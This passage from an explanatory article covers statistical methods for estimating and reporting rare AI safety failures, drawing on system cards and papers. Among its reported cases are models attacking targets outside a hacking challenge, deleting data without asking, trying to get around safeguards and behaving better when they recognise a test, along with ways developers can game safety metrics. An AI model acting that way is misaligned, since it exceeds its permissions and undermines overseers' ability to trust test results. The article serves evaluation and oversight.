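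Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models before and after safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, which can lead a company to release a dangerous system.

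The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 powers on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The method is therefore better for deciding which risks need more testing than for certifying that a rate is below a limit.

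Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute but misses other harmful replies. In a smaller test with full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many.

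### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity toward harmful replies, sample from the copy and then correct for the difference:

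estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability of the reply under the real model / probability under the unsafe copy].

Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the real model is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, an evaluator who sampled 500 of the real model's replies would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

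On 313 harmful requests and five open models, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The chance of a harmful reply can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Phi-4 had a 0.00009% chance of giving a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%, about 200,000 times higher. A low estimate for one prompt therefore gives little assurance about the same request in different words.

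Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst-case risk for unseen queries. But they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both the test and the "unseen" queries. Forecasts for new kinds of request could be much less accurate.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most commercial systems. It can also miss harmful replies that the unsafe copy rarely produces. False alarms can inflate the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one of 500 replies, and both models are equally likely to produce that reply, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true rate in the example above.

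Other methods do not use the unsafe copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and uses more of the sampling budget on partial replies that seem to be heading toward a failure. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies to one prompt and add up their exact probabilities. If the judge is right, the sum is a lower bound on the risk, so it cannot show that the risk is small.

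#### Reaching a rare failure in stages

RARETRAP, from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial systems. It breaks one rare event into several less rare steps. To find prompts that make a model write more than 20,000 tokens, it sends 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest replies and creates variations of those. It repeats this until enough replies pass the target. Each completed step has a probability of 10%, so

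estimated probability = 0.1^(number of steps) × share of the last set that reaches the target.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length cutoff for the top tenth of replies rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. After these three steps, about a third of replies reached 20,000 tokens, which gave an estimate that 0.034% of all replies would be that long. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of direct samples would contain only about one such reply. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In four checks on open models, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, but the checks did not cover the rarest events.

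The method uses a small language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, and the choice of that model can greatly change the result. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong reply was 54.5% with prompts from one small model and 0.9% with prompts from another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how common failures are in deployment. The method is more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

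The tests of RARETRAP covered only overlong and repetitive replies, which waste money but are seldom dangerous. These are also easy cases for the method, because length and repetition vary by degree. An agent that leaks a password may give no warning in its earlier behaviour. To apply RARETRAP to such failures, an evaluator would first need a score for how close a reply came to failing.

### What all of these methods assume about future use

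Every method in this section requires some link between the test inputs and the inputs the system will meet later. Kaur shows that a test with no failures on one mix of requests puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another, because a system might fail on every request of a kind that makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use.

The mismatch can be large. Kaur compared two popular test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The difference is partly intentional, because the tests imitate attackers, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to show how well they do so.

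The assumptions differ in detail. The rule of three and the bootstrap treat future users as new draws from the same population. Jones and colleagues assume that the mix of queries stays the same as their number grows, and they leave out attackers who adapt. Importance sampling estimates the risk for the prompts it is given, and RARETRAP for prompts it generates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that some methods vary the input while keeping the way the model replies fixed, whereas others look at varying replies to a fixed input. Two estimates for the same model may therefore describe different risks.

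A staged release replaces some of these assumptions with evidence from real use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars, where each period of safe driving supports the next, larger stage. For a chatbot, 1,000 conversations without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 0.3%, so a first stage of 10,000 conversations could produce up to about 30 failures. If that stage has none, the limit drops to 0.03%, and a next stage of 100,000 conversations could again produce up to about 30. Doubling the scale each time would reduce this to about six failures per stage, but a thousandfold expansion would take ten stages instead of three.

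This works only if the company notices failures when they happen, keeps the same version throughout and adds users who resemble the earlier ones. If the first stage consists of programmers and the next of teenagers, the limit from the first does not apply to the second, and the company should start again with a small group of teenagers.

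## Report the results so that rare failures stay visible

Publishing only an average can hide rare failures, even when an evaluator has measured them well. AI companies publish most of their safety results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Two cards from September 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, show current practice. Both companies released newer models in November, covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

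| Model | Test | Published summary | What a reader cannot work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Single harmful requests | Share of prompts with a harmless reply, with a margin of error | The upper limit on failures where the score is perfect |
| Fable 5.1 | Multi-turn conversations, including self-harm | Share of conversations handled well throughout, with a margin of error | How many turns went wrong in a failed conversation |
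| Fable 5.1 | Malicious coding requests | Share of runs refused | How many requests ever succeeded |
| Fable 5.1 | Influence campaigns | Median score of eight runs | The best run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hard cases from real use | Share of safe completions | The failure rate in ordinary use |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated mental health conversations | Share of messages that follow policy | Share of conversations with a violation |
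| GPT-6 Astra | Multi-turn jailbreaks | Share of cases in which the model withstands all n attempts | The result with production safeguards on |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents in simulated workplaces | Share of runs with a bad outcome, by type | The number of runs and the margin of error |

Anthropic summarises its results on mental health by conversation and OpenAI by message, so nobody can compare them. If 95% of messages were safe in conversations of ten messages each, anywhere from 5% to 50% of the conversations could contain an unsafe one, depending on how the unsafe messages were spread.

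Anthropic's self-harm results show how much the unit of measurement can matter. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 0.7% of single messages, but it responded inappropriately at some point in 40% of simulated conversations. The simulated users try to steer the model toward harm. Length alone can't explain the gap, because a conversation with an independent 0.7% risk per turn would need about 73 turns to reach 40%. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figures were 0% and 6%.

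### Hard cases and ordinary use

OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives similar warnings for its mental health tests and its tests for users under 18. The warnings are right, but readers still don't have a failure rate for ordinary use. If OpenAI published how common each kind of case is, readers could reweight the results to get one.

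A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation and had two models write a new one. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

| Severity | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
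|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% |
| Level 3 or above | 34 flags (0.063%) | 73 flags (0.135%) |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

If OpenAI had published only the share of tasks with any flag, readers couldn't have seen the serious cases, which make up fewer than 1 in 200 of Astra's flagged tasks. The counts also let readers calculate intervals that OpenAI doesn't give. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for level 3 and above is about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the improvement is probably real. The count of zero at level 4 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 15,000.

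However, the simulation covers only one turn per task, so it can't show how often a whole task goes wrong or whether small oversteps lead to larger ones.

The workplace test results don't include these counts. Giving Astra a policy on when to ask for the user's approval lowered its overall rate of bad outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%. But leaks of private data rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. These small increases could easily be due to chance, but nobody can check without knowing the number of runs.

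Some outside evaluators' results in the same card include counts. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A reader can work out from the second result that the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%.

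### Perfect scores and small differences

Anthropic gives no margin of error where readers most need one, on a perfect score. On its consumer app, Fable 5.1 handled 94% of self-harm conversations well, with a margin of 7 points, while the older Fable 5 scored 100% with no margin. If the margins are 95% intervals, their size implies about 50 conversations per model. A perfect score on 50 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

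Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%. By the same estimate, with about 50 conversations per model, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so Anthropic is right to call the two models comparable.

Scores close to 100% also make differences in failures look small. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on single harmful requests was 94.67%, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5. The failure rates are 5.33%, 3.66% and 2.91%, so Fable 5.1 failed 46% more often than Opus 5 and 83% more often than Mythos 5. In its executive summary, Anthropic describes this as "somewhat more often". In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic calls the harmless response rate "slightly lower" than Opus 5's and gives no figure. Many people read only the summary, so it should include the failure rates.

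A vague upper bound has a similar effect. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The Fable 5.1 card gives the same bound for similar behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. If an agent needs 100 completions to finish a job, a bound of 0.01% per completion allows such attempts in up to 1% of jobs.

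An average over repeated runs doesn't show how many requests ever succeed. Anthropic sent each of 61 malicious coding requests to Fable 5.1 ten times, and the model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs. The other 59 runs could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries is between 10% and 97%.

The influence-campaign test has the opposite problem, because it measures how well a model could help someone cause harm. A version of the model with less safety training scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 when told to discourage people from voting. Someone running such a campaign could discard the weaker attempts, so Anthropic should publish the best of the eight scores next to the median.

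### What clinical trials do

Investigators in a drug trial can usually choose from dozens of results, so they rank them before the data come in. They name one primary endpoint in the protocol, recruit enough patients to detect a worthwhile difference in it, and list the secondary endpoints separately. If a drug misses its primary endpoint but does well on a secondary one, the usual conclusion is that another trial should test the secondary result.

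Some comparisons will look good by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. An AI company can guard against this by choosing one primary result for each decision and filing that choice with an outside evaluator before testing starts.

Rare harms seldom occur often enough in a trial to serve as a primary endpoint, so a primary endpoint does not protect against them. Trial investigators have a separate guideline for reporting harms, CONSORT Harms 2022, which builds on the checklist that many medical journals require for trial reports. It replaced a 2004 version that investigators had applied inconsistently. Several of its rules apply to AI evaluation with little change.

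| Rule for trials | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Explain how you defined harms and looked for them | Name the judge and its instructions, and state whether it read every turn |
| Give the numbers for each group, with the denominator | Give failures and totals for each system |
| Explain how you found and selected harms that you had not planned to measure | List new kinds of failure that reviewers noticed in the transcripts |
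| Report zero if no harm occurred | Write "0 of 1,000 users", not "none found" |

The 2004 version also criticised reports that listed only harms affecting more than a certain share of patients, such as 3%. An AI company that listed only failures occurring in more than 1% of runs would leave out a database deletion that happens once in 500 runs.

### What official guidance adds

NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. The estimate for the wider population usually has a larger margin of error.

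Suppose, for example, that six of the 61 malicious coding requests nearly always succeed and the others never do. Another ten runs of each request would give almost the same result, so the margin of error for this fixed set is close to zero. For malicious coding requests in general, the margin is about 7 percentage points, because the test contains only 61 different requests. A company that publishes a margin of error should state which of these two margins it is reporting.

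Legal rules are less specific. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments but doesn't prescribe an aggregation function or an interval. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for rigorous and reproducible evaluations and also lets developers choose how to summarize the results.

### A minimum report

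A report can keep rare failures visible with a single table. The table needs the target quantity, counts at each level (turns, episodes and users), a measure of whether any failure occurred, a measure of the tail, a separate count of the most severe failures, and uncertainty intervals. It should also show how the systems rank under at least two aggregation functions.

We can test this format on systems A and B, the invented pair with 100 failing turns each. Suppose both give advice about medicines, and a failure is advice that could harm a user who follows it once. The evaluator therefore chooses the share of users with at least one failure as the primary result. Suppose also that two of A's failures recommend a lethal dose, each to a different user, and none of B's do. The brackets contain two-sided 95% intervals.

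| Item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of users with at least one failure in ten conversations of ten turns | The same |
| Primary result: users with a failure | 100 of 100 (96% to 100%) | 1 of 100 (0.03% to 5.4%) |
| Conversations with a failure | 100 of 1,000, or 10% | 10 of 1,000, or 1% (0% to 3%) |
| Failing turns | 100 of 10,000, or 1% | 100 of 10,000, or 1% (0% to 3%) |
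| Average turn failure rate of the worst five users | 1% | 20% (0% to 60%) |
| Users given a lethal dose | 2 of 100 (0.2% to 7.0%) | 0 of 100 (0% to 3.6%) |
| Rank by users with a failure | Second | First |
| Rank by the worst five users | First | Second |

The intervals for conversations, turns and the worst five users come from resampling whole users. Each of A's users had exactly one failure, which would not happen in real data, so every resample gives the same result and A has no intervals in those rows.

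B is clearly better on the primary result. The lethal doses are the most serious failures, but the test is too small to show which system produces more of them, and A's two cases justify an investigation before release. B's interval for the worst five users is wide because the figure depends on one person, and a second similar user would double the figure.

Below the table, the evaluator should list the versions of the system, the test and the judge, the settings, any runs left out and why episodes ended. Small changes in these can change a result substantially. In its July card, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In the September card, it reported 4.8% for the same model. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had changed the safeguards in the test. A reader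 without those details might conclude that Opus 5 had become less safe.

Recording the settings also makes errors easier to correct. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used extended thinking because a default in Anthropic's software had changed. Anthropic published corrected results.

### Objections to publishing several summaries

A company that publishes eight numbers can advertise the best one. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of any model with safeguards on in one of its prompt-injection tests on coding agents. That is true per attempt, where attackers succeeded 12.80% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 15.76% against Sonnet 5 with thinking. But they succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in 35 against Sonnet 5.

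A difference of one scenario is too small to matter, and readers can check the ranking only because Anthropic published both columns. A company that publishes a single number can be just as selective without outsiders knowing. Companies can prevent most selective reporting by naming the primary result in advance and using the same table for every release.

A yes-or-no release decision can use several limits instead of a single threshold, by requiring the system to meet all of them. Adding limits doesn't make a wrong release more likely, because a system that breaks one limit can pass only if the test of that limit misses it. It does make it more likely that a good system will be rejected. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good system, the system has a 23% chance of failing at least one. A company should therefore keep the list of binding limits short and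 publish the other figures for information.

Developers may also object that minimums and any-failure counts put companies that run larger tests at a disadvantage. A company that runs 5,000 conversations and finds three grave failures looks worse than a rival that runs 50 and finds none. Reporting intervals largely solves this. The first company can show that its failure rate is below about 0.18%, while the rival can show only that its rate is below about 7%. If regulators and customers judge systems by the upper limit, a company gains by testing more.

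The last objection is that publishing tail results helps attackers. In the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. An attacker can learn from these figures to target computer use first.

However, a business deciding whether to let the model operate its computers needs the 4.1% figure, because the overall 1.0% would mislead it. The failure rate is also much less useful to an attacker than a working attack. Companies can publish the rates by type of task and share the successful prompts only with outside evaluators. If a weakness is easy to find and the company can fix it within weeks, delaying publication until it is fixed seems reasonable.

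### How a published number can be gamed

Once people act on a metric, developers have a reason to improve it even without making the system safer. One easy way is to end conversations early. Suppose 1,000 users each have a job that takes 20 turns, and the assistant has an independent 2% chance of failing on each turn. If the developer limits conversations to ten turns, every user needs two conversations to finish.

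| Measure | No limit | Limit of ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 332 of 1,000 (33%) | 366 of 2,000 (18%) |
| Failing turns | 400 of 20,000 (2%) | 400 of 20,000 (2%) |
| Users with a failure | 332 of 1,000 (33%) | 332 of 1,000 (33%) |
| Conversations that finish the job | 100% | 50% |

The failure rate per conversation falls by almost half, but users are no safer and have more work to do. Anyone who saw the other rows would notice this. However, some users would give up after the first conversation, which would also lower the share of users with a failure, so the report needs to include the number of unfinished jobs.

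An assistant can raise its share of safe messages by padding the conversation with harmless replies. If it gives one unsafe reply among five, it scores 80%. Adding 15 harmless replies, such as polite questions, raises the score to 95%, but the user has still received the unsafe reply.

OpenAI found a related problem in HealthBench, its test of medical answers, where longer answers have more chances to earn points. It now deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. Among the five models in the card, this adjustment moves GPT-5.6 Terra from first (58.7) to a tie for second (57.0) and GPT-6 Astra from third (56.9) to first (58.3). OpenAI publishes both scores and the average answer length, so readers who disagree with the size of the deduction can judge for themselves.

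A developer can also choose which part of a service to count. In an earlier version of the coding test, a safety classifier passed most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers never succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but they succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on the whole service. Anthropic reports both figures. A company that reported only the first would make its model look perfect and hide the failure rate its customers face.

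The system being tested can also distort the result if it behaves better when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model showed these signs, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the original 53%. Written recognition therefore does not explain the improvement, but a model may also recognise a test without writing it down.

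Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of recognition in 50.6% of its samples from Astra at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.
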